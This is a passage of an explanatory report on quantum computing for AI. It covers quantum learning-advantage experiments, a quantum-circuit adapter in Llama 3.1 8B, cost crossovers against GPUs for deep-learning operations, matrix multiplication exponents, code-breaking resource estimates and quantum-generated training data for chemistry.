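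Error correction had not yet made the algorithm more reliable overall. For sequences of up to eight numbers, the circuits on logical qubits did about as well as the same circuits on unprotected physical qubits, and for nine numbers they did worse. The largest run chose a portfolio from 12 assets, using 12 logical qubits, 97 physical qubits and 2,132 two-qubit gates. It used two layers and did better than random guessing, but worse than a version with one layer. A classical computer can check all 4,096 possible portfolios of 12 assets almost instantly.

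Perlin and colleagues used HHL to solve the Poisson equation, which describes quantities such as electric potential, on a ring of four points. This amounts to four equations that can be solved by hand. The circuit used 48 physical qubits. After the team discarded runs in which certain qubits gave a result that should be impossible, the final state matched the expected one with a fidelity of up to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Two rounds of mid-circuit error correction improved the result, but adding two more could make it worse, because error correction introduces errors of its own.

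The error rate of a whole computation is hard to predict from the error rates of its parts. The HHL circuit needs 14 magic states and 28 two-qubit gates between logical qubits. Perlin and colleagues estimate that, if each failed about once in a thousand uses, the total error would be roughly 4%. But more than 30% of runs gave one of the impossible results and were discarded. They suspect that errors too small to matter in one gate combined with errors from later gates, and that more frequent correction or a better decoder could prevent this. The compiler also affected accuracy. When they allowed the machine more attempts at preparing a state, the compiler moved the ions less efficiently, and accuracy fell even in runs that never used the extra attempts.

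The experiment demonstrates that the components can work together, but with only four equations it cannot test the speedup that HHL promises.

### Learning from quantum data

The hardware experiments with the strongest evidence of an advantage measure how many copies of an unknown quantum state, or uses of an unknown quantum process, a learner needs, rather than how much time it takes. Measuring a quantum state destroys it, so each copy gives only limited information, whereas a classical record can be read repeatedly.

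There are three standard ways to measure a qubit, called X, Y and Z, and measuring in one way destroys the information that the other two would have given. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2021) designed a task around this fact in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments*. Each n-qubit state in the task has a secret pattern, which assigns X, Y, Z or nothing to every qubit. Measuring the qubits according to this pattern gives an even number of 1s 97.5% of the time for half of the states, and an odd number 97.5% of the time for the other half. Every other pattern gives even and odd numbers equally often. Only after all the measurements does the learner see two patterns and have to say which one is the secret.

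A learner who measures one copy at a time has to choose the measurements before seeing the two patterns. Suppose the learner measures each of 20 qubits in a random way, and the secret pattern involves 15 of them, which is typical. All 15 choices match the pattern in only about one in 14 million copies. Better methods exist, but Huang and colleagues proved that any method that measures one copy at a time needs a number of copies that grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ for n qubits. Unlimited classical computing power can't reduce that requirement, because fewer measurements wouldn't collect enough information.

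A learner with a quantum memory can store two copies and measure each qubit of the first together with the matching qubit of the second. This joint measurement shows whether the two qubits' X, Y and Z results would agree, but not the results themselves. All three comparisons can be made at once, although X, Y and Z can't all be measured at once on a single qubit. The number of disagreements is even about 95% of the time along the secret pattern and 50% of the time along any other. Measuring one pair of copies therefore gives evidence about every possible pattern, and in theory the number of copies needed to tell the two patterns apart doesn't grow with n.

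Huang and colleagues tested this on Google's Sycamore processor with up to 40 qubits, 20 for each copy. The chip misread individual qubits 3% to 7% of the time. The team trained a small neural network on simulated states of fewer than eight qubits, then used it to interpret real measurements of states with up to 20. With one-at-a-time measurements, they could not reach 70% accuracy for states of ten or more qubits within 5,000 copies. The joint measurements reached that accuracy with far fewer copies than the proven minimum for any one-at-a-time method. *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform* (2025) puts the reduction in this experiment at a factor of about 100,000.

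In a second task, the learner had to find out whether unknown quantum processes would look the same if time ran backwards. Both methods used each process 1,000 times. The method with quantum memory did this in 500 runs of two uses each, and the standard method in 1,000 runs of one use each. A classical learning program then looked for groups in the data without being told what to look for. It separated the two types of process cleanly using data from the quantum-memory method, but found no separation using data from the standard method.

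Later experiments extended the result to other hardware and noisier memories. *Entanglement-enhanced learning of quantum processes at scale* (2024) describes tests at IBM on up to 64 qubits and a practical use of the method in learning the noise in a quantum computer's gates. The amount of data needed grew by a factor of about 1.33 for each additional qubit, compared with at least 2 without a quantum memory. Over 20 qubits, the data needed would grow by a factor of about 300 instead of at least a million. The photonic experiment of 2025 reduced the data needed the most. It used beams entangled with a reference to measure how an unknown process shifted the amplitude and phase of light in 100 modes. Although the entanglement was imperfect, the experiment needed about 600 billion times fewer samples than a conventional scheme.

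In *Noise threshold for learning with quantum memory* (November 2026), Chen, Xiao and colleagues worked out how good such a memory has to be. In their task, one qubit of an entangled pair goes through an unknown process while its partner waits in memory. The quality of the memory depends on what fraction of each of the X, Y and Z signals survives the wait. For methods that use fully entangled pairs, they proved that an exponential advantage is possible only if the squares of the three fractions add up to more than 1. If noise weakens all three signals equally, at least about 58% of each must survive. They conjecture that the same limit applies to every other method that keeps no quantum data from one use of the process to the next.

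Chen and colleagues then tested nine pairs on a superconducting processor called Wukong 180, adding noise of known strength that weakened the X and Y signals. When 88% of these signals survived the added noise, learning with the memory took about a twentieth as many uses of the process as learning without it. When only 56% survived, learning with the memory took more than twice as many. The two methods needed the same number of uses at 64% survival, as the team had predicted from the chip's own errors. In a separate test, a three-qubit error-correcting code for the memory lowered this break-even point from 66% to 58%.

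Small choices in the analysis can create a false advantage in experiments like this. The processor's built-in correction for misread qubits would have exaggerated the joint signal from nine pairs by 39%, so Chen and colleagues used the uncorrected counts.

In the experiments on Sycamore and Wukong 180, the researchers created the "unknown" states and processes on the same chip they used to study them. Their control software had a written description of each one, and a classical computer could have used it to answer immediately. As in the task that Danaci and colleagues studied, the advantage exists only for a learner who has no such description and receives the quantum states themselves, for instance from another quantum computer or a sensor. Huang and colleagues say that suitable sensors, and devices for moving their output into a quantum memory, did not yet exist at the time of their work.

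For the same reason, these results don't carry over to text or images, which a classical computer can read completely and as often as it needs. This difference is also why Tang's classical algorithms don't remove the advantage. Huang and colleagues proved an exponential reduction in the number of copies needed for principal component analysis of an unknown quantum state. Tang's method for this task needs to look up entries of the matrix, and when the matrix describes a physical state, measuring those entries precisely enough takes exponentially many copies.

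*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025), a paper from Google researchers, defines quantum advantage for models that generate new examples, as language models do. A quantum computer has this advantage if it learns to generate the desired outputs substantially better than any classical computer can. The outputs can be classical data, quantum states or quantum circuits. In earlier experiments, quantum computers sampled from distributions that are hard for classical computers, but they did not learn those distributions from data. A model could meet the new definition on a specially chosen distribution without being any better at writing text, so an advantage on ordinary language would need separate evidence.

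### Quantum circuits inside Llama

In May 2026, the company Multiverse Computing added a small quantum-circuit component to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters, and ran that component on an IBM quantum processor. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the component reduced the model's perplexity by 1.4%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 9 is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among nine equally likely words.

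The component, called an adapter, sits in the seventh of Llama's 32 layers, where the model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. The adapter divides the list into 1,024 groups of four and rotates each group in four-dimensional space. A four-dimensional rotation has six adjustable settings, so the adapter adds 6,144 parameters. The rest of Llama is unchanged.

The quantum processor carries out each rotation as follows:

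1. It loads the four numbers as the amplitudes of two qubits, after a classical computer has scaled them so that their squares add up to 1.
2. It applies a short two-qubit circuit that performs the rotation.
3. It measures both qubits, and repeats the whole procedure 8,192 times.
4. A classical computer takes the square roots of the measured frequencies, which gives the sizes of the rotated numbers. Their signs are lost, so it copies the signs of the original numbers instead.

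The classical computer then does the rest of Llama's calculation. The Live Science headline *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer* is misleading, because Aizpurua and colleagues trained the adapter entirely on classical computers.

The reported perplexities also appear to come from classical calculations. According to the results caption, the values came from the IBM processor, but Aizpurua and colleagues explain elsewhere that computing perplexity on quantum hardware would take too many resources, so they simulated the processor's noise instead. They ran shorter examples on the processor itself, including two multiple-choice questions that the original model had answered wrongly.

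| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Added parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 8.877 |
| Adapter with groups of four, no noise | 6,144 | 8.752 |
| The same adapter with simulated quantum noise | 6,144 | 8.759 |
| One rotation of all 4,096 numbers, with copied signs | 8.38 million | 8.618 |
| An ordinary matrix in the same place | 16.77 million | 8.585 |

A classical chip running the same adapter would do at least as well, because it can calculate each rotation exactly. Exact calculation gives the figure of 8.752, and simulated quantum noise makes the result very slightly worse. Aizpurua and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer can simulate their two-qubit circuits. They describe the hardware run as a test of feasibility and do not claim a computational advantage.

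The quantum processor was also far slower than a classical one. It could run 64 rotations side by side, but the 1,024 rotations for one token still took 3 minutes and 6 seconds. A complete run took 4 hours and 24 minutes and covered about 83 tokens, judging by the number of circuits. A classical processor can do the rotations for one token in microseconds, because they take only about 16,000 multiplications.

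Lower perplexity is not evidence of a speedup, because perplexity depends on which function the model calculates, not on how many steps the calculation takes. Training a few thousand extra parameters can lower perplexity no matter which chip later does the arithmetic. To show that quantum hardware helped, an experiment would have to use an adapter that a classical computer could not run, or could run only more slowly.

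The rotations could still be a good design for a classical adapter, and the controls give some evidence on this. An ordinary matrix did better than the rotations but added about 2,730 times as many parameters. A fairer comparison would be with LoRA, a standard method that adds a product of two thin matrices. The smallest LoRA adapter at that point in Llama would have about 5,000 parameters. Aizpurua and colleagues suggest that this comparison would favour their method, but they did not run it.

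A closer comparison used a compressed version of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. Compression had raised its perplexity from 24.10 to 35.31. With adapters at 210 places in the model and about 4 million added parameters, ordinary matrices and rotations both lowered perplexity to 32.47. Rotations with copied signs, the version that the quantum processor can run, lowered it only to 32.88. Rotations therefore had no clear benefit over ordinary matrices with the same number of parameters, and losing the signs in measurement made the results worse. In other controls, random rotations raised perplexity, which confirms that the training mattered but does not show that any quantum effect contributed.

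The training text may also explain part of the improvement. English Wikipedia made up 22% of that text, and the perplexity test, WikiText, consists of Wikipedia articles. On broader tests of knowledge, the adapted Llama scored within one percentage point of the original. Aizpurua and colleagues highlight two questions that only the adapted model got right, one about planetary rings and one about genetics, and it still did better on both when they repeated each question 20 times at three settings of randomness. But they selected these questions from MMLU, a large test on which the models' overall scores differed by only 0.2 points, so the adapter cannot have corrected many more answers than it spoiled.

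Aizpurua and colleagues expect larger circuits to be more useful. In noiseless calculations, perplexity kept falling as they rotated larger groups of numbers. They point out that a ten-qubit circuit with about 2,000 settings can perform a rotation that would take about 524,000 parameters to describe in their own format. Present hardware is too noisy to take advantage of this. When they simulated three-qubit rotations on SmolLM2 with the IBM processor's noise, perplexity rose to nearly 1,200, and with four qubits the model produced random text.

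Lower noise would not by itself create a speedup, because a classical computer can store the same 2,000 settings and simulate the ten-qubit circuit, which has only 1,024 amplitudes. Even Llama's full list of 4,096 numbers fits into the amplitudes of 12 qubits, which a laptop can simulate easily. A 50-qubit circuit would be hard to simulate, but with this way of loading data, it would act on a list of about 10¹⁵ numbers. The computer would have to load that list and read out the result for every token.

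## Cost estimates: when a quantum computer would beat GPUs at deep learning

The quantum processor that ran the Llama adapter took minutes to do arithmetic that a classical chip can do in microseconds. A quantum computer with slower steps can still finish first if its algorithm needs far fewer of them and the problem is large enough. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how large deep learning problems would have to be for this to happen and compared the results with the sizes that developers use.

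### The crossover calculation

Their method builds on a framework by Sukwoong Choi, William Moses and Neil Thompson. It begins with the number of operations that the same money buys on each machine in the same time. Three factors favour the GPU:

- A gate on a superconducting quantum processor takes about 10³ times as long as an operation on a GPU.
- Error correction slows the quantum computer by about another 10².
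- For each dollar, a GPU does about 10⁸ times as many operations in parallel.

Multiplying these gives a slowdown of about 10¹³. Gundlach and colleagues also derive this figure from cloud prices. IBM charged $1.60 per second for a 27-qubit processor, while an Nvidia H100 GPU rented for $2 to $4 an hour. By their estimate, a dollar spent over one second buys about 10⁵ logical operations on the quantum computer and 10¹⁸ operations on GPUs.

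This estimate favors the quantum computer. A 27-qubit processor is too small to run a useful error-corrected program. The estimate also counts one quantum gate as equal to one GPU operation, but an operation such as multiplying two numbers can take hundreds of quantum gates.

If a classical algorithm takes N steps and a quantum one takes √N, their running times are equal when 10¹³ × √N = N, so the crossover size is 10²⁶. More generally, if the classical steps grow as Nᵇ and the quantum steps as Nᵃ, the crossover size is 10 to the power 13/(b − a), which is enormous when the exponents are close.

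There must also be a quantum computer large enough to run a problem of that size. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a problem with N items needs about log₂ N logical qubits, or 87 for 10²⁶ items. At an error rate of one per thousand gates, their formula gives about 4,000 physical qubits for each logical qubit, or roughly 350,000 in total. That is far more than any current machine has, but fewer than some published designs for code-breaking machines require.

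Time is the harder limit. Searching 10²⁶ items takes about 10¹³ quantum steps, or three years at 10⁵ steps per second. Gundlach and colleagues allow one month for the search, because developers use these operations as parts of a larger job. If quantum computers became about six times faster while GPUs stayed the same, the crossover size would fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ and the search would fit into a month.

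### Applying it to each part of deep learning

The table applies the present slowdown of 10¹³ to the operations in the survey, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors. The fifth column gives the slowdown at which a quantum computer would break even at today's problem sizes.

| Operation | Quantum against classical steps | Crossover size | Size in practice | Slowdown needed | QRAM for classical data? |
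|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering n data items | log n against n | 5 × 10¹⁴ items | Up to 10¹³ tokens | 2 × 10¹¹ | Yes |
| Hyperparameter search | √N against N | 10²⁶ settings | Several hundred | About 20 | Yes, unless a small sample can replace the training data |
| Choosing an action | √N against N | 10²⁶ actions | About 10⁵ for a language model's next token | About 300 | Only if the actions' values are stored |
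| Attention over N tokens | N^1.5 against N² | 10²⁶ tokens | About 10⁶ | About 1,000 | Yes |
| Multiplying N × N matrices with error ε | N²/ε against N³ | 10¹³/ε rows | About 10⁴ | 10⁴ × ε | Yes |
| Running a trained network | Neurons against connections | 10¹³ connections per neuron | About 17,000 | About 17,000 | Yes |
| Training a very wide network as a kernel | log n against n | 5 × 10¹⁴ examples | Up to 10¹³ tokens | 2 × 10¹¹ | Yes |

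Clustering is the task where a quantum computer comes closest to beating GPUs. A quantum version of k-means, the standard method, has a running time that depends only weakly on the number of items if the data fall into clear clusters. It would overtake GPUs at about 50 times as many items as there are tokens in a large training set, but developers usually cluster whole documents, of which there are far fewer.

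The full formulas are less favourable to the quantum method. To group n items with d features each into k clusters, it takes about k²d + k^2.5 steps, while the classical method takes ndk. When d is large, the quantum method becomes faster only above about k × 10¹³ items, or 10¹⁶ for a thousand clusters. The comparison also assumes that the classical program reads every item, although it could often cluster a random sample instead.

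In hyperparameter search, testing each candidate takes a complete training run. With 400 settings, Grover's algorithm would need about 16 runs instead of 400, but it would have to do them one after another inside the quantum computer, while a developer using classical computers can do all 400 at once. The algorithm also fails if the same settings give a different score each time, as they do when training involves fresh random choices. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a search would need at least 10²⁴ settings for Grover's algorithm to be useful.

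They suggest that a search for the weights might be large enough, at least in networks whose weights can take only two values. A network with just 100 such weights has about 10³⁰ possible settings, which is above the crossover size. But Grover's algorithm would need about 10¹⁵ steps to search them, which would take more than 300 years at 10⁵ steps per second, and a modern network has billions of weights. Developers train networks by following gradients, which avoids searching all the combinations.

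For reinforcement learning, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a quantum search would need more than 10²⁰ possible actions to beat GPUs. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from on each move. Planning ahead can make the search much larger, since there are about 10²⁰ sequences of eight moves. But the quantum computer would have to evaluate a position at every step of the search, usually with a neural network, which would multiply the running time.

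The quantum method for attention works only if each of the N tokens depends strongly on a small number k of others. It then takes about √(N/k) times fewer steps than the classical method. For a million tokens that each depend on 100 others, that is 100 times fewer steps, which makes little difference against a 10¹³-fold slowdown.

One proposal for ordinary neural networks speeds up the sums that each neuron calculates. When a trained network runs, the number of quantum steps grows with the number of neurons, while the number of classical steps grows with the number of connections. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 405B, a Meta language model with about 17,000 connections per neuron. The method would speed up this model by at most a factor of about 17,000, even if its other overheads were negligible.

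The same method does worse during training. Its running time grows with the 1.5th power of the product of training samples and training rounds, while the classical time grows in direct proportion to that product. Once the product exceeds about 300 million, the quantum method takes more steps than the classical one, even before accounting for the slowdown.

Other training proposals could give larger speedups under strict conditions. One needs very sparse weights, small learning rates and a training process that loses information in a particular way. Another would speed up Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, but nobody has shown that it would beat ordinary gradient descent.

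The kernel proposal in the last row of the table applies to extremely wide networks, whose training reduces to solving a system of linear equations. The proposal uses HHL to solve that system, and its developers checked that the MNIST digits meet the necessary conditions. However, the method returns only the trained network's answers, not weights that a classical computer could use afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues are highly sceptical of all claims of exponentially faster training.

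### Matrix multiplication

A speedup would matter most for matrix multiplication. The quantum method in the table treats a row of one matrix and a column of the other as quantum states and estimates their overlap, which gives one entry of the product. Estimating all N² entries with an error of ε takes about N²/ε steps.

For N = 10,000, the textbook method takes 10¹² steps, or about half a millisecond on an H100. With an error of 1%, the quantum method takes about 10¹⁰ steps. At 10⁵ steps per second, that would take 28 hours. At about a dollar per second, it would cost around $100,000, compared with less than a ten-thousandth of a cent for the GPU time.

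Even if we ignore the error, each matrix at the crossover size would have 10¹³ rows and 10²⁶ entries. Multiplying them would cost about 10²¹ dollars on either machine, or several million years of the world's economic output.

Asking for less output helps only a little. If nearly all entries of the product are zero, a quantum algorithm takes about N^(5/3) steps. The crossover against the textbook method then falls to about 6 × 10⁹ rows, which is still hundreds of thousands of times too large. If the user wants only one entry, a quantum computer needs about √N steps under favourable conditions, but a classical computer can calculate it in N steps, so the crossover is again 10²⁶.

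#### The exponent is exactly 9/4

Some classical methods are faster than the textbook one. In 1969 Volker Strassen divided each matrix into four blocks and found a way to multiply them with seven block products instead of eight. Repeating this inside the blocks takes about N^2.81 steps. Later methods reduced the exponent to 2.371177. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

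OpenAI's proof did not construct the algorithm, and according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), it gives no matrix size at which the method would be competitive. Within weeks, Pass (2026) gave an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Like Strassen, Pass divides the matrices into blocks and reduces the number of block multiplications, but the savings come from multiplying polynomials.

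Pass's construction combines the inputs so that c polynomial multiplications produce c + 1 complete products and part of another. For large c, this increases the output by a fraction of about 2/c, while the inputs have to be longer by about 3/c. Repeating the trick in many variables leads to an exponent just above

3/2 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The exponent is still 2.26 when c is 100. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) both extended the result to every number system in which division works. The second paper also proved that this approach cannot bring the exponent below 9/4.

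On 24 November OpenAI proved that no other approach can either. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the theorem concerns arithmetic circuits, which combine numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Any such circuit that exactly multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted.

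The proof is by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could repeatedly shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI has formalized the value of the exponent in Lean.

Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. If it were, the best classical algorithm would need hardly more steps than there are entries to write down, so the quantum method could save almost no steps. With an exponent of 9/4, the quantum method can still save a factor of up to N^(1/4) over exact arithmetic circuits.

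But this saving is tiny. Ignoring constants and the error ε, the crossover against the N^(9/4) algorithm comes when N^(1/4) = 10¹³, which means 10⁵² rows. Each matrix would have 10¹⁰⁴ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will use the N^(9/4) algorithm at realistic sizes, so the textbook method and Strassen's are more realistic comparisons. Against Strassen's, the crossover comes at about 10¹⁶ rows.

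The lower bound also doesn't apply to classical methods that, like the quantum one, give approximate answers. The sampling step in Tang's algorithm can estimate the overlap of two vectors from about 1/ε² samples, however many entries they have, with the same kind of error as the quantum estimate. Doing this for every entry of the product takes about N²/ε² steps, compared with N²/ε on the quantum computer. The quantum computer therefore saves only a factor of 1/ε, which doesn't grow with N. That saving would make up for a slowdown of 10¹³ only if the user needed about 13 correct digits, and AI developers often work with numbers that have only two or three.

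### Earlier estimates and what has changed

Two earlier studies concluded that quadratic speedups are too small. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) calculated how long a quantum computer with such a speedup would have to run to catch up with a classical one. If one step takes a time t on the quantum computer and u on the classical one, the quantum computer catches up after t/u quantum steps, which take a time t²/u.

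They counted Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1 and are usually the slowest part of an error-corrected program, and estimated that each takes 170 microseconds. A search step with only 100 Toffoli gates would take 17 milliseconds, while a classical processor core could do the equivalent in about 33 nanoseconds. The quantum computer would overtake a single core after 2.4 hours and 3,000 cores after about a year.

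The break-even time was much longer in a realistic example. For a quantum version of simulated annealing on a problem with 512 variables, it was 320 days against one core, or 880,000 years if classical computers could divide the work a million ways. With a quartic speedup, which reduces N steps to the fourth root of N, the 880,000 years would fall to about five hours.

In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) compared a single GPU from 2020 with a hypothetical quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per gate. They calculated that multiplying two 16-bit numbers needs about 200 resource-intensive three-qubit gates, so the entire quantum computer could do 10,500 multiplications per second. The GPU does 195 trillion per second, about 2 × 10¹⁰ times as many.

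This slowdown is smaller than 10¹³ because Hoefler and colleagues compared one chip with another and ignored their prices. At the cloud prices Gundlach and colleagues use, the quantum processor costs about 2,000 times as much per hour as the GPU. Dividing 10¹³ by 2,000 to remove this price difference gives 5 × 10⁹, so the two estimates roughly agree.

Hoefler and colleagues also estimated how much computation each search step could involve if the quantum computer had to beat a classical one within two weeks. With a quadratic speedup, the limit was a fifth of one 16-bit multiplication, even against a single special-purpose classical chip. With a cubic speedup it was 45,800 multiplications, and with a quartic speedup it was 2.8 million.

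They estimated that their quantum computer could read or write at most a billion bits per second, a ten-thousandth of the GPU's rate. It would take 91 minutes to read DeepSeek-V3's 685 gigabytes of parameters once, while the GPU would take about half a second. They advised looking for problems with little data and a large speedup.

Quantum designs have improved since then, at least on paper. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) assumes a Toffoli gate every 15 microseconds, about 11 times faster than in the 2020 paper. But the 2020 paper had already considered a tenfold improvement, and even with that, the annealing example would have taken 8.8 years against a thousandfold classical parallel speedup. Classical chips have also become several times faster.

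The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to Bitcoin mining, which is a search for a number that passes a simple test. Even if a quantum computer could run the test in one microsecond, Grover's algorithm would make it equivalent to a classical machine doing 0.25 trillion tests per second, while a popular mining machine does 110 trillion. With realistic gate times, the quantum figure would be more than ten billion times lower.

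### Why code-breaking is different

The same slow hardware could break public-key encryption, because the speedup is far larger and the input is tiny. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowered the estimate to under a million, though the computation would take about a week.

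Two papers in March 2026 reduced the estimates for breaking elliptic-curve encryption, which uses much shorter keys. Babbush and colleagues at Google calculated that breaking a 256-bit key takes at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. A design with 1,450 logical qubits needs only 70 million gates. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, reached much lower physical qubit counts with neutral atoms. Lasers can move the atoms, which makes it practical to use error-correcting codes that link distant qubits. One of their codes stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones.

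| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 1 million | About a week |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | About 26,000 | About 10 days |

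The atomic designs assume error checks every millisecond and combine techniques that experimenters have demonstrated only separately. No existing machine can break these keys, but better algorithms alone have made the task much easier. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) compares the Google paper with a 2017 estimate of 230 billion Toffoli gates, about 2,500 times the Google paper's figure.

Google withheld its circuits for security reasons and published a cryptographic proof that they exist. In June 2026, another group openly published a design that needs resources comparable to Google's for the main step, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

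The 10¹³ slowdown hardly matters for breaking elliptic-curve keys. The best general classical attack on a 256-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸, steps. The quantum attack takes 90 million gates, which the slowdown makes equivalent to about 10²¹ classical steps, so the quantum computer is still faster by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. If the number of gates grows as the cube of the key length, the quantum computer overtakes the classical one at about 130 bits, half the length of a standard key.

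*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts broad practical uses for machines that can run between 10⁹ and 10¹² operations. Breaking an elliptic-curve key takes fewer operations than that. At the crossover size, where a quantum computer would start to beat GPUs, a Grover search takes 10¹³ steps and matrix multiplication takes at least 10²⁶.

### Which assumptions matter

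Gundlach and colleagues tested their forecasts by varying the assumed hardware growth rates and multiplying the algorithms' running times by factors from 10⁻³ to 10⁴. In almost every case, a quantum advantage in matrix multiplication came after 2050. More qubits made little difference, because most of these algorithms are limited by time. Faster gates helped with matrix multiplication, but gate speeds would have to improve faster than classical chips did under Moore's law.

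If quantum processors became as cheap per hour as GPUs, the slowdown would fall to about 5 × 10⁹, and the crossover for matrix multiplication to 5 × 10⁹/ε rows. Breaking even at 10,000 rows with an error of 1% would require a slowdown of no more than 100. Superconducting machines are unlikely to reach that through faster electronics alone, because each layer of Toffoli-type gates takes at least as long as a measurement, as Babbush and colleagues point out. Photonic machines might be faster, but their costs are less well known.

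Buying more quantum computers doesn't change the crossover, since the calculation already compares equal spending, and Grover's search divides poorly among machines.

Better error-correcting codes could help more. Cain and colleagues estimate that their codes need about a hundredth as many physical qubits as the standard surface code. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the slowdown grows as the 1.5th power of the number of physical qubits per logical qubit, so the new codes could cut it by a factor of a thousand. But that model describes surface codes on superconducting chips, and error checks take a thousand times as long on the atomic machines that could use the new codes.

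Comparing energy instead of time gives a similar result. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation at full speed. To match that, a quantum computer doing 10⁵ logical operations per second would have to run on 35 billionths of a watt. If it drew just one kilowatt, it would use about 3 × 10¹⁰ times as much energy per operation as the H100.

Cheap QRAM could reverse the result for clustering and for the kernel method. Gundlach and colleagues think QRAM might currently limit some algorithms to about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, items. The crossover for clustering is several hundred times larger, so no clustering problem is both large enough for a quantum computer to beat GPUs and small enough for QRAM. The slowdown would have to fall below about 3 × 10¹⁰ for such a problem to exist.

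If QRAM worked at any size, quantum processors cost no more than GPUs, and better codes made each operation another thousand times cheaper, the slowdown would be about 5 × 10⁶. By the simple formula, a quantum computer would then beat GPUs at clustering above roughly 140 million items, which is well within the size of real datasets, provided that the clusters were clear and no classical sampling method did as well. Matrix multiplication would still need at least five million rows, and 500 million with an error of 1%.

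## Indirect effects: quantum data for AI, and AI that designs quantum algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues considered quantum computers that would do part of an AI model's own calculations. A quantum computer could also help indirectly, by calculating properties of molecules and materials that a classical model then learns to predict. The training examples would be atomic structures and their energies, which are classical data even if a quantum computer produced them, so the model could train on GPUs without QRAM.

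### Quantum computers as a source of training data

Neural networks learned to predict protein shapes by training on a large collection of known structures. Many other problems in chemistry and physics have no such collection. In *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, published on Quantum Frontiers, the theorist Robbie King gives the examples of the iron-molybdenum cluster that bacteria use to fix nitrogen and the Fermi–Hubbard model of electrons on a grid. King suggests a lack of data may be the main reason AI hasn't solved such problems. Laboratory experiments are too difficult, slow and unreliable to supply the data, so a quantum computer may be the only practical source.

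King expects a classical model to learn well when a system has a fixed number of adjustable parameters, because physical quantities usually change smoothly with those parameters. For example, the energy of two bonded atoms follows a smooth curve as they move apart, and a model trained on a few dozen points on the curve can predict the rest. The quantum computer would calculate those points, and the trained model would run without it.

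King also argues that a single molecule cannot be a hard problem in the sense of complexity theory, because it takes only a fixed amount of computation. In practice, though, that amount may be more than any classical computer can manage.

The more parameters a system has, the more combinations a model must cover, and King describes a type of system for which no feasible amount of training data might be enough. The number of independent parameters grows with the size of the system. A quantum computer can efficiently calculate some measurable property of the system, and a quantum experiment can confirm the answer, but a classical computer cannot calculate the property efficiently for typical parameter values. Each new prediction might then require a quantum computer. Training data also don't help a classical learner predict the labels based on discrete logarithms, but theorists designed those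 labels for that purpose.

King's conditions exclude some well-known demonstrations, such as Google's random-circuit experiments. Their samples look featureless, and a second run gives an unrelated list, so a model has nothing to predict. The conditions also exclude any property that hardly varies with the parameters, because a classical program can output its typical value. King's one example of a qualifying property from a real device comes from Google's experiment on running random circuits forwards and backwards. Nobody knows how common qualifying properties are in natural molecules and materials.

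### Classical AI as a rival

Much of chemistry may not need a quantum computer even for the training data. Researchers simulate moving atoms with force fields, which are formulas for the forces between them. Traditional force fields are fast but less accurate than calculations based on quantum mechanics, which are slow. Nawalgaria, who manages AI products at Google, describes neural networks that learn the forces from these slower calculations, which ordinary computers can run. The chemistry software company Schrödinger has used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to look for faster versions of these networks.

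The datasets are already large. Meta's Open Molecules 2025 contains more than 100 million density functional theory calculations, for systems of up to 350 atoms. Microsoft's Skala is a neural network that replaces an approximate term inside density functional theory. Microsoft trained it on much more accurate classical calculations on small molecules. It predicts the energy needed to separate a small molecule into atoms with a typical error of about one kilocalorie per mole, the usual target for useful predictions in chemistry.

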